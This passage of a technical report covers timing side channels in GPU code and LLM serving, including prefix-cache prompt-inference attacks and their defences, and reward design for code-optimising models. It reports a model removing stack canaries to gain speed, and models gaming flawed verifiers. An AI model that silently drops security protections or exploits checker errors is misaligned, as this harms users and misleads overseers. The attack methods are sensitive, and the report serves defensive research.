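Mittal and colleagues describe a taint-tracking system by Hayes and others that already applies part of this, since it never marks thread or block identifiers as sensitive. But it looks for sensitive data in GPU memory, not timing leaks. It also treats loop counters as harmless, which is unsafe for timing if a secret determines when the loop ends. The rules for votes and loops are inferences from the type systems for ordinary processors.

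### Numerical kernels with little to leak

Many numerical kernels would pass these checks easily. Karimi and colleagues describe dense matrix operations, which GPUs are designed to run, as having regular, predictable timing. In an ordinary matrix multiplication, the number of loop iterations and the memory addresses depend on the sizes of the matrices, not on the numbers in them, so the code has no secret-dependent branches or addresses even if every number is secret.

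An optimiser could still add a leak to such a kernel. If it made the kernel skip all-zero blocks, the running time would reveal how many of those blocks there were. If it switched to a sparse format, which stores only the nonzero numbers, the memory addresses accessed would depend on where those numbers were. Either change could greatly speed up the kernel on benchmark matrices with many zeros.

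## Timing leaks in language-model serving systems

Language models run mostly on dense matrix kernels, whose timing reveals little. The leaks in this section come from the software that decides which kernels to run. This software can save time by skipping work, and whether it skips work may depend on what another customer typed earlier.

### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

A language model processes the whole prompt before producing the first token (a word or part of a word) of its reply, then produces the rest one token at a time. For each token in the prompt, it calculates a set of numbers that depend only on that token and the ones before it. In prefix caching, the server reuses these numbers when a later prompt begins with the same text.

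In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100 and a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. An optimiser rewarded for a short time to first token would therefore gain a speedup of about 4.6 times whenever such a prefix was in the cache.

If all customers share one cache, any customer can test whether another recently sent a particular text. Recovering unknown text is harder. The serving engine vLLM stores prefixes in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so a guess affects timing only if all 16 are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸³ possible blocks. But many business prompts follow a template, such as a request for the transactions of a numbered account in a given month. An attacker who knows the template only has to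 guess the account number, and Addagada argues that checking one number takes a single request.

That is optimistic for the attacker. By the same measurements, one extra block of 16 tokens saves only about 0.9 milliseconds, which network noise could easily hide. The attacker can't simply repeat the request either, because the first attempt puts the guess into the cache.

The size of the leak also depends on the server. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the timing gap between cached and uncached prompts grew with prefix length and model size, and shrank on a faster GPU. The gap almost disappeared on a busy server, where requests spent most of their time waiting.

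### An audit of 17 live services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial services for shared caches in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then an "attacker" account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers compared the time to first token for the attacker's prompts with that for completely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind and a significance level of 10⁻⁸.

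The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. OpenAI did this for a model that turns text into numerical vectors. Its chat model shared a cache only within each organisation, as documented. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the results, so the audit does not describe these services today.

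Three of the seven shared caches were detectable after the victim had sent the prompt once, two only after five requests, and two only after 25. Gu and colleagues suggest that some providers send requests to several servers with separate caches, so one request fills only one cache.

The audit shows that an attacker could learn whether someone had sent a known prefix, but not that an attacker could read other people's prompts. The researchers tried to extract prompts token by token and failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. Unlike Pennas and colleagues, the researchers found no clear relationship between model size and leak strength on a commercial service. Providers may run larger models on more GPUs, which would narrow the timing gap.

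### Why isolation matters more than constant time

A prefix cache breaks the first rule of constant-time code because the server branches on whether a prompt matches stored text. The time saved on a match reveals that the match occurred. A constant-time comparison can be slower than one that exits early and still be useful, but a constant-time prefix cache would give users no benefit because every prompt would have to take as long as an uncached one.

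The rules would also reject a cache that serves only one user. Such a cache doesn't leak information between users, since all a user can learn from a fast reply is that they have sent the same text before.

The property to test is therefore isolation between users: the text of one user's requests must not affect the timing of another's. Let T(x | h) be the time to first token for an attacker's prompt x after other users have sent the requests h. The server isolates users if

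T(x | h₁) and T(x | h₂) have the same distribution

for every x and every pair h₁ and h₂ that differ only in their text. The number of requests, their lengths and their arrival times must be the same in both. Without this condition, any shared server would fail, because heavy use by one customer slows down the others.

### How to test isolation between users

A harness could adapt the audit as follows:

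1. It creates a victim account and an attacker account on a test server.
2. For the first input class, the victim sends a random prompt. The attacker then sends one with the same long prefix and a different ending.
3. For the second class, the victim sends an unrelated prompt of the same length before the attacker sends theirs. This keeps the load equal. In the original audit, the second class had no victim request.
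4. It mixes the two classes in random order and uses new text for every measurement, because each attacker prompt also enters the cache.
5. It compares the attacker's times to first token and reports a leak if they tend to be shorter in the first class.

For step 5, Gu and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This finds the largest gap, D, between the cumulative curves of the two classes. With n measurements per class, the probability of a gap this large by chance is approximately

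p ≈ exp(−nD²)

With 250 measurements and α at 10⁻⁸, D has to be at least about 0.27 for the test to detect a leak. Suppose the service has ten servers with separate caches and picks one at random for each request. After one victim request, only about 10% of the attacker's prompts reach the server that cached the victim's prefix, so D is at most about 0.1 and the test misses the leak. After 25 victim requests, about 93% of the servers have cached the prefix.

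A harness could instead use SILENT with a negligible-leak threshold. In either case, it should test an otherwise idle server with long prefixes, since heavy load can hide a leak. It also needs a positive control in which one account sends both prompts and the cache should produce a visible timing difference. The audit found no such difference at DeepSeek, even though the provider's token counts confirmed that the cache was working. If the control shows no timing difference, the harness should treat the result as inconclusive.

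Timing requests one at a time misses leaks in the order of replies. Some servers process waiting requests with the longest cached prefixes first, so an attacker can submit many guesses together and see which reply arrives first. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) reproduced an attack based on this order. Without a defence, it recovered between 68% and 82% of the sensitive tokens, depending on the model, with up to 10,000 guesses per token.

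The test also has to match the type of cache. A semantic cache stores finished replies and reuses one when a new question has a similar meaning. A test for this type should have the victim and attacker send differently worded versions of the same question.

### What a serving optimiser could share

The simplest rule is to let the optimiser reuse stored work only within one user's requests. vLLM supports this through `cache_salt`, which adds a value to the cache key so that requests with different values never match. The harness or the login system should set the value, because an optimiser that controlled it could give every user the same one. A salt does not work for a semantic cache, which matches requests by similarity and needs a separate index for each user.

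Researchers disagree about how much of the benefit of caching remains when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect much of it to remain, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical prefixes. Pennas and colleagues cite measurements in which up to 30% of reuse was between users. In Yan and Zhang's tests on public prompts, separate caches increased the median time to first token by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

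Much of the text that users' prompts share is not secret, such as the instructions an application puts before every question. Addagada proposes sharing the cache for this opening and separating it by user from the point where their prompts diverge. For a 2,000-token opening and 119 private tokens, the estimated time to first token, calculated from the earlier timings rather than measured, is 41.2 milliseconds, which would keep 93% of the benefit of full sharing. Someone other than the optimiser would also have to mark where the public text ends, as with the secrecy markings for ct-verif.

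Pennas and colleagues instead let users share prefixes until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, then isolate only those prefixes. They report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than full separation. But this defence allows some sharing before it reacts, so it does not meet the definition of isolation above.

### Mirage: making cached replies look uncached

Yan and Zhang keep the shared cache but delay some replies so that an attacker cannot tell whether the cache helped. Their system, Mirage, works in four steps:

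1. The provider marks prefixes that may lead to private text, such as the opening of a medical consultation.
2. Mirage counts how many different continuations each user tries after a marked prefix. Exact repeats do not count, and the count fades over time.
3. It sends the reply to the first continuation without delay. If the user quickly tries another, it starts delaying replies.
4. It picks a target time, τ, near the slow end of recent uncached requests. If the first token was ready after t, it delays the whole reply by max(0, τ − t).

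Delaying only the first token would let later ones pile up and arrive in a burst, which would reveal the delay. When several guesses arrive together, Mirage also releases the replies in random order.

The security argument limits how much an attacker can learn from each guess. Let H be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits, so that a name drawn from 1,024 equally likely ones has H = 10. Let δ be the total variation distance between the first-token times of cached and uncached prompts after the delay. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Yan and Zhang prove that a delayed guess reveals at most δ bits. If N₁ guesses escape the delay and reveal at most one bit each, an attacker who wants to be almost certain of the secret needs at least

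k ≥ N₁ + (H − N₁)/δ

guesses. The proof depends on three conditions:

- The provider has marked the prefix, Mirage counts all the guesses under that same prefix, and the delay is active.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the cache.
- The first-token times of cached and uncached prompts differ by no more than δ.

Yan and Zhang estimate δ at about 0.06 from how well a classifier distinguished delayed cached replies from uncached ones. With H = 10 and one undelayed guess, the attacker would need at least 151 guesses. But the classifier gives only a lower limit on δ. Other classifiers, which also used the gaps between tokens, did somewhat better on the largest model. Converting their results the same way gives a δ of up to 0.26, which lowers the minimum to 36 guesses, although noise may explain part of the difference.

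The bound is also loose, because an attacker who tested the 1,024 names one at a time would need about 512 guesses on average even without Mirage. The measured attacks are therefore better evidence. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage reduced one attack's success rate from 92.4% to 0.2%, another's from 59.4% to 0.4%, and the reply-order attack's from 68.8% to zero.

An attacker can wait for the count to fall between guesses. An idealised version of this attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. It assumed that the count fell to zero before every guess and that the victim's text stayed in the cache throughout. Yan and Zhang argue that other traffic would push the text out first, but this is less certain on a quiet server. An attacker with many registered accounts might get one undelayed guess from each, since Mirage keeps a separate count for every user.

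Mirage adds little delay when nobody is probing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the first request after a marked prefix took 150 milliseconds, versus 149 without a defence. During an attack, the same request took 418 milliseconds. When 64 users shared one marked prefix at 16 requests per second, requests took 611 milliseconds with Mirage, 542 with no defence and 1,858 with separate caches. Separate caches were slower because the GPU had to process the same prefix for every user. At half that load, all three took about 90 milliseconds. These tests used A40 GPUs and models no larger than 14 billion parameters.

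The isolation test would probably reject Mirage because each measurement uses a new prefix. If the provider had marked those prefixes, the attacker would always get the undelayed first reply. Mirage can delay that reply too, but this increases the first request's time from 150 to 417 milliseconds.

### What a network observer can learn

Isolation between users doesn't protect against someone who watches a user's network traffic. Encryption hides the text of a reply but not the size and timing of its packets. Many services send each token as soon as it is ready, so an observer can follow the pace of the reply.

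Speculative decoding makes the speed of a model's output depend on the text. A small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable passages appear faster. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work by Carlini and Nasr that used these timing differences to tell prompts apart.

McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and added random spaces to avoid cached replies. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

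Each classifier's score was the area under its precision–recall curve, where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Most of the information came from packet sizes. One type of classifier averaged 89% across the 28 models with sizes alone and 71% with timing alone. For Google's models, timing was slightly more informative than size.

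The paper also projects that, for 17 models, an observer could find at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. The data cannot establish this, because even with no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.026%. At that rate, an observer who caught 20% of the target conversations would have about 13 false alarms for each correct detection.

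None of the three defences tested on versions of GPT-4o mini was enough on its own. Adding random padding to each packet lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, which hides packet sizes but leaves timing unchanged.

Rewarding low latency could lead an optimiser to undo such defences, for example by sending every token immediately instead of in groups of five. The isolation test would not detect this change, because it does not let one user's text affect another's timing. The harness could bar the optimiser from editing the code that forms and sends packets. For stronger protection, that code could send packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, but this would use more bandwidth and slow replies.

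## What training and agent experiments have put in the reward

An optimiser that removes a protection against timing leaks loses reward only if the reward includes a check for the leak. The published formulas for training kernel-writing models reward compiling, correct output and speed. Experiments on other kinds of code have trained models on speed alone, on a security score, on noisy timings, and on verdicts that are sometimes wrong.

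### SuperCoder: correct output and speed

Wei and colleagues trained SuperCoder to rewrite assembly code that GCC had already optimised at `-O3`. The reward for a candidate P′ is

r = 0 if P′ fails to compile or fails any test

r = t(P) / t(P′) if P′ passes every test

where t(P) is the running time of GCC's version. The reward has no security term.

The data set contains 8,072 programs, whose assembly averages 130 lines. The researchers kept 200 for evaluation and trained the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on the rest. Before training, the model's output passed all the tests for 61.4% of the evaluation programs, with an average speedup of 1.10. After training, it passed them for 95.0%, with an average speedup of 1.46. These averages count a wrong or slower program as a speedup of 1, since a user could keep GCC's version instead. A reward that gave partial credit for passing some of the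 tests led to a slightly lower average speedup of 1.38.

Wei and colleagues also examined the changes that Claude Opus 4, which they prompted but did not train, made to the 200 evaluation programs. In roughly a quarter of the programs that passed their tests, it had removed the stack canary, a value that a function checks before returning to detect stack damage from a memory overflow. Removing the check saves a few instructions and leaves the output unchanged unless an overflow occurs. The prompt asked for highly optimised code and did not mention security.

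About as many programs had a simplified algorithm, a category that includes replacing custom code with library functions such as `memcmp`. This function compares two blocks of memory and typically stops soon after the first difference. Stopping early is harmless in a contest program, but in code that checks API keys it would create the same leak as `equal_early`. The analysis did not cover SuperCoder's own output, so it does not show whether training on speed makes such changes more common.

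### SecureCodeRL: a security term with nothing to penalise

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, add a security score to the reward:

R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec

R_func is 0.2 if a Python program has valid syntax, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. R_sec comes from Bandit, a tool that scans Python source for risky constructs such as `eval`, which runs text as code. R_sec is 1 if Bandit finds nothing. Bandit does not time programs, so R_sec would not reflect a leak like the one in `equal_early`.

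Sijwali and Saha evaluated four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 programming problems each. Bandit found no issues in any of the programs, so every program received the full 0.4 for security. Adding the same amount to every score cannot change which program scores higher, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the security term had any effect. They also didn't train a version without the term for comparison.

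Even the clean result is weak evidence that the code was safe. With no findings in 20 programs, the true rate of findings could still be as high as 14%. In the paper's larger benchmark, 3.7% of the programs from a bigger model in the same family had security findings. At that rate, a set of 20 programs would have no findings 47% of the time.

The average reward was 0.40 or 0.41, so nearly all of it came from the security term. The best version passed at least one test on only one of the 20 problems. A leak test added to a reward in the same way would also reward code that does no useful work, because a function that returns immediately has no timing leak.

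### How noisy timings disrupt training

Speed is hard to measure reliably enough for training. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, cite earlier work in which noise produced an apparent speedup of 1.91 times between identical programs. They built DMC-Optim, a set of programming-contest problems with tests that run long enough to separate fast solutions from slow ones. Of its 2,723 problems, 1,302 had a wide enough spread of running times to use for training on speed.

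The main measure is the share of the model's solutions that are correct and rank in the fastest half of human solutions. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 18.0% when trained on correctness alone with the original tests. Adding average running time to the reward barely helped, giving 18.0% or 18.9% depending on the formula. The original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few tens of milliseconds could decide which program looked faster.

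Longer tests raised the share to 21.7%, but they also raised it to 20.6% when the reward ignored speed. Rewarding raw running time on these tests reduced the share of solutions that were correct at any speed from 46.9% to 43.1%.

When the researchers timed programs on the machines that were also running the training, an unchanged program's rank among human solutions shifted by an average of 41.2 percentage points between measurements. They therefore moved the timing to separate machines, where each program ran in isolation. The speed of these machines still drifted, and correcting for the drift raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

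Slow timing drift should affect a leak test less than it affects a speed reward, because the test can interleave its two input classes, while a speed reward often compares candidates timed at different moments. Interference from other programs would still add noise to both.

The most successful reward ranked each solution against human solutions, test by test. A solution earned the full reward if it was correct and its average rank was in the top 30%. Otherwise it earned the lowest. The table compares this with other ways of combining correctness and speed for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

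| Reward | Correct at any speed | Correct and in the fastest half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass/fail result for correctness and speed together | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Correctness required, then a pass/fail bonus for speed | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Correctness required, then a graded bonus for speed | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Separate pass/fail scores added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed alone | 0% | 0% |

The uncertainty between training runs is about 1.4 points for both columns. Chambon and colleagues think the graded bonus did worse because it passed more of the timing noise on to the model. Adding separate scores lowered correctness because fast but wrong programs could still earn some reward. This mattered less for a larger model, CWM 32B, which reached 49.9% in the fastest half with the added scores and 50.4% with the single pass/fail result.

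They also trained with larger batches, which average out more of the noise. This improved the fastest-half score by up to 35%. They discarded results more than 30 training steps old, because the timing machines might have sped up or slowed down since then.

SuperCoder improved with a plain speedup reward, which seems to contradict these results. One likely reason for the difference is that SuperCoder only has to make a working program faster, whereas a model trained on DMC-Optim has to write a correct solution from scratch. Chambon and colleagues describe speeding up a working program as the easier task. An optimiser that rewrites constant-time code also starts from a working program, so it is closer to SuperCoder in this respect.

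### Training on verdicts with random errors

A leak test would also introduce wrong verdicts into the reward. Several groups have studied this problem by training models with checkers that make errors at known rates. They call it a false positive when the checker accepts a wrong answer, whereas in leak testing a false positive is a false alarm. The terms "false pass" and "false failure" are clearer. When the checker is a leak test, a false pass is a missed leak, with rate β, and a false failure is a false alarm, with rate α.

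Suppose the errors are random. A clean candidate then passes with probability 1 − α and a leaky one with probability β. The difference is

J = 1 − α − β

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain why J matters. The usual training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so only differences in reward count. J is the average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one, and it is 0.85 when α = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

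*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing the verdicts of an accurate checker. The model learned when J was positive, learned nothing when J was zero and got worse when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that the final model solved 20.8% of the problems when trained with an accurate checker. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% if most of the errors were false failures and 14.6% if most were false passes.

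Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with no errors. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% it was much larger. The experiment was small, so these estimates are quite uncertain. At 20%, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

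Reversing a whole group is a mild error. If a share p of the groups is reversed, the model learns the opposite lesson from those groups and the right lesson from the others, so on average it still moves in the right direction, at 1 − 2p of the normal strength.

A leak test judges each candidate separately, so its random errors would be more like those in another of their experiments, which reversed the results for individual answers. Reversing 10% of these results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though the lower figure comes from only two training runs. When 10% of whole groups were reversed instead, the best score was 0.891.

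The same error rate can also affect models very differently. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark when the verdicts were reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.85% it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Leak tools often make predictable errors. Dudect misses nearly every small slowdown when it takes too few measurements, and if Jasmin's type checker rejects a safe program once, it will reject that program every time. A model can learn to produce leaky code that such a tool accepts, or to avoid safe code that the tool rejects.

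Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Egashira and others planted predictable false passes in a checker for arithmetic problems. With the normal checker, the trained model solved 85.6% of the problems. When the word "python" could trigger a false pass, the model solved only 0.6%. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger brought too little extra reward.

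The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained from it. This is a bad sign for leak tests, since early exits are common in ordinary code and a model would need little exploration to find one.

Predictable false failures can also do harm. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats but 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. It always gave the same verdict on the same answer to the same problem, as a type checker would.

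The average score fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% afterwards, even though J was at least 0.35 for every format, which is high enough to predict learning under the theory for random errors. Correcting for the errors raised the score to 31.9%.

The correction needs only the false-failure rate, ρ. It gives an accepted answer a weight of ρ and a rejected one a weight of ρ − 1. With ρ = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer then has an average weight of

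0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0

If 10% of wrong answers pass, a wrong answer has an average weight of

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7

The model therefore learns by moving away from wrong answers. For a statistical leak test, ρ would be α, which the user sets in advance. But the true false-alarm rate can be much higher than α, as it sometimes was for the plain t-test. The false passes in this experiment also did not depend on the format, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction would help with leaks that a test reliably misses.

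Models do not always exploit a weak checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a paper on unit tests that accept some wrong programs, cites an audit in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks in two popular collections accepted a wrong patch. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. In another, the checker was a language model that could be swayed by phrases typical of careful reasoning, and 94.26% of the trained model's answers became just "Thought Process:".

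An optimiser rewarded for speed has a stronger incentive to exploit a checker's errors than the models in these experiments had. Their wrong answers earned no more than correct ones when they passed, whereas a leaky candidate that passes can earn more than a clean one if it is faster. Under the reward of Wei and colleagues, `equal_early` could earn nearly 16 times as much as `equal_ct` each time it passed. An error rate that did little harm in these experiments could still lead an optimiser to prefer leaky code.

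### Leak tools outside training

None of these training runs had a timing-leak test in the reward. Only a systematic search could establish whether anyone has published a run that did. In the known examples of language models working with leak tools, the models were not being trained.

The earliest of these examples is ZeroLeak, from 2023, in which language models patched code with known leaks and analysis tools checked the patches. An optimiser would need a similar loop, in which a model proposes code and a tool checks it for leaks. But the results were not used to update the models' weights, so ZeroLeak provides no evidence about what a model learns when it is repeatedly rewarded for passing such checks. Its models also had to remove leaks from bad code, whereas an optimiser has to speed up good code.

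Trail of Bits now publishes instructions that explain constant-time testing to coding agents. An agent that follows them can find and fix a leak before submitting its code. But if the reward depends only on speed and correct output, skipping the test carries no penalty, and fixing a leak may lower the reward by slowing the code. The harness would have to run the test itself for the result to affect the reward.

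Liao and colleagues had a language model design circuits for the FALCON signature scheme. They intended the circuits to run with fixed latency but did not verify this, so the circuits' speed is known but it is unclear whether their running time depends on secrets. CryptOpt did not need a leak test to rule out early exits because its mutations cannot add a branch, but a language model can write code that includes one.

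## Turning a test result into a reward: gates, penalties and inconclusive results

A language model can write an early exit at any time, so the harness needs a leak test and a rule for turning the test's result into a reward. A gate gives no reward unless the candidate passes. A penalty reduces the reward when the test reports a leak. Either rule can remove the incentive to write leaky code, but only if the test catches enough leaks. The break-even points below are calculated rather than taken from training runs. They use measured error rates, except where the text marks a rate as assumed.

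### When a leak pays

Suppose clean code earns a reward of 1, and a faster but leaky version earns 1.3 if it passes the test. Under a gate, the leaky version earns 1.3β on average, where β is the probability that the test misses the leak. If there are no false alarms, the leaky version earns more than clean code when 1.3β is greater than 1, so the detection rate has to be above 23% for clean code to earn more.

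With a penalty of 1, the leaky version always earns 1.3 but loses 1 each time the test catches it, so the test has to catch it more than 30% of the time.

False alarms make both thresholds higher, because they reduce what clean code earns. If d is the detection rate, α the false-alarm rate, s the reward for leaky code that passes and K the penalty, a leak is unprofitable when

gate: s(1 − d) < 1 − α

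penalty: K(d − α) > s − 1

With α = 0.09, the thresholds rise from 23% to 30% for the gate and from 30% to 39% for the penalty.

The difference d − α is the quantity J from the experiments on noisy verdicts, in which a model could learn as long as J was above zero. Both conditions reduce to J > 0 when s = 1, but a positive J is not enough when a leak makes code faster.

The required detection rate rises quickly with the speed reward (here without false alarms):

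| Reward for leaky code that passes | Detection rate needed with a gate | Detection rate needed with a penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 23% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 44% | 80% |
| 16 | 94% | No rate is high enough |

A gate handles large speedups better than a fixed penalty does, because a candidate that fails the test loses its whole reward, however large. A fixed penalty has to be larger than the most reward a candidate could gain by introducing a leak.

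Capping the speed reward also helps. In the earlier example, with plain speedup as the reward, `equal_early` earned almost 16 times as much as `equal_ct`, and a gate would need a detection rate of 94% to cancel that advantage. The ratio was only about 1.8 under the formula of Tehrani and colleagues, which lowers the required rate to 45%, and 2.1 under that of *AMDKernelVault*, which lowers it to 52%.

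A weighted sum works like a penalty and can rank an incorrect program above a correct one. With Sijwali and Saha's weights, a program that runs but prints nothing earns 0.64 if its security score is perfect, while a correct program with a security score of 0 earns 0.60. A harness can avoid this by requiring correct output before it gives any credit for passing the leak test.

### Break-even with measured detection rates

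The table applies both rules to the error rates that Dunsche and colleagues measured for RTLF and dudect on the leak that slowed one input class by 1%. It shows the average reward when a leaky candidate that passes earns 1.3.

| Tool | Measurements per class | Clean code, either rule | Leaky code, gate | Leaky code, penalty of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTLF | 30,000 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
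| RTLF | 500,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| dudect | 30,000 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| dudect | 500,000 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Whichever tool the harness uses, the leak raises the expected reward under both rules with 30,000 measurements and under neither with 500,000. But even with 500,000, dudect misses about half of these leaks, so under a gate the leak would still raise the expected reward if it slightly more than doubled the reward for code that passes. With RTLF, it would have to multiply that reward by about 39.

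A small timing leak can come with a large speedup, because the speed reward depends on average running time, while the leak test measures how much running time differs between secrets. An optimiser could remove a slow protective step, making every run 30% faster and leaving only a 1% difference between secrets.

Average rewards are the right comparison for training methods that compare several answers to the same problem. *Rate or Fate?* models how the share of bad answers, p, changes over time:

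dp/dt = −η p²(1 − p)² (f_good − f_bad)

Here η is the learning rate and f is the average score of each kind of answer after the method adjusts for the group's mean and spread. If leaky candidates score higher on average, their share grows, but the factor p² makes this growth slow while they are rare. With the same difference in scores, a leak in 1% of candidates spreads about 80 times more slowly than one in 10%. A leak that lowers the score also takes a long time to disappear once it is rare.

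A search that keeps only its best-scoring candidates is easier to fool, because a leaky candidate may need to pass only once.

### Why the t statistic makes a poor penalty

A harness could subtract more reward for a larger t to avoid a sharp threshold, but t also grows with the number of measurements. In the earlier example of a 50-cycle leak, a penalty of 0.1 per unit of t would subtract 0.18 with 2,500 measurements per class and 0.71 with 40,000. If the leak adds 0.3 to the speed reward, it raises the total reward in the first case and lowers it in the second, although the code is identical.

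An optimiser could also lower t by adding random delays. Delays that double the standard deviation halve t, but the timing difference between secrets remains, and an attacker can average out the added noise by taking four times as many measurements.

Clean code would also lose reward, because the absolute value of t averages about 0.8 for clean code at any sample size. The penalty would average 0.08 and vary randomly, which could hide real differences in speed.

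An estimate of the timing difference in nanoseconds avoids these problems, and tacet reports one with a 95% range. Its source code also lists how many requests an attacker needs to exploit leaks of different sizes. A leak of 10 to 100 nanoseconds takes about 100,000 simultaneous web requests, one of 100 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds takes 1,000 to 10,000 requests, and a larger one takes fewer than 100. The code comments describe these figures as rough guides for setting priorities, not guarantees.

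Even so, a penalty based on size would let an optimiser gain reward by trading small leaks for speed. If a 20-nanosecond leak is penalised by 0.1 but the extra speed adds 0.3, the reward rises by 0.2, and KyberSlash shows that a leak of about that size can expose a whole key. It is safer to use a gate for every leak above the negligible-leak threshold, Δ, and give the estimated size to the optimiser only as feedback.

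### Retesting

When a test misses too many leaks, the harness can run it several times and require every run to pass. This catches more leaks but rejects more clean code. With a 9% false-alarm rate and three independent runs, the rule rejects 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%, of clean code.

The table applies different rules to RTLF's detection rates for the 1% shift, assuming α = 0.09 throughout.

| Reject a candidate if | Clean code rejected | Leaks caught, 30,000 measurements per test | Leaks caught, 500,000 measurements per test |
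| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single test reports a leak | 9% | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| At least one of three tests does | 24.6% | 53.6% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two of three do | 2.3% | 13.0% | 99.8% |
| All three do | 0.07% | 1.2% | 92.7% |

With 30,000 measurements, requiring a candidate to pass the test three times is enough to make leaky code score lower than clean code. Under a gate, the leaky version's average reward falls from 1.01 to 0.60, while clean code's falls from 0.91 to 0.75. With 500,000 measurements, the same rule mostly just rejects clean code, and rejecting a candidate only if two of the three tests report a leak works better.

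Combining the data from all three tests works better than counting passes. In a simple model with normally distributed noise, a single test on the combined 90,000 measurements would catch about 63% of the leaks, compared with 53.6% for counting passes, at the same 24.6% false-alarm rate. The tlsfuzzer manual likewise advises users who need more precision to merge the data from repeated runs and analyse it as one set, provided the test conditions match.

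All of this assumes the tests are independent, so retesting won't help with false alarms from badly chosen input classes. A harness can check for these by repeatedly testing code known to be clean. According to tlsfuzzer's manual, the p-values from such runs should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to zero, the setup is biased.

### Scoring an inconclusive result

Some tests are inconclusive. *Enum UnreliablePolicy*, a page in tacet's documentation on docs.rs, describes two ways to handle unreliable measurements. The page recommends `FailOpen`, which passes the test, for noisy machines where "some coverage is better than none", and `FailClosed`, which fails it, for security-critical code on quiet, dedicated machines.

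tacet also has two similarly named checks that differ on this point. `assert_constant_time` fails on an inconclusive result, but `assert_no_timing_leak` allows it. A harness that used the second one would reward code for being hard to measure.

The table shows how each choice affects the average reward under a gate for three candidates, using made-up rates. The first is clean and easy to measure, with 85% passes, 5% false alarms and 10% inconclusive results. The second is clean but hard to measure, with 19% passes, 1% false alarms and 80% inconclusive results. The third is leaky and just as hard to measure, with 5% passes, 15% reported leaks and 80% inconclusive results. Clean code that passes earns a reward of 1, and leaky code that passes earns 1.3.

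| An inconclusive candidate | Clean, easy to measure | Clean, hard to measure | Leaky, hard to measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as a pass | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Counts as a failure | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Is left out of the average | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Goes to a verifier | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The last row assumes a sound verifier that clears 70% of the clean code it receives, with no reward for the rest.

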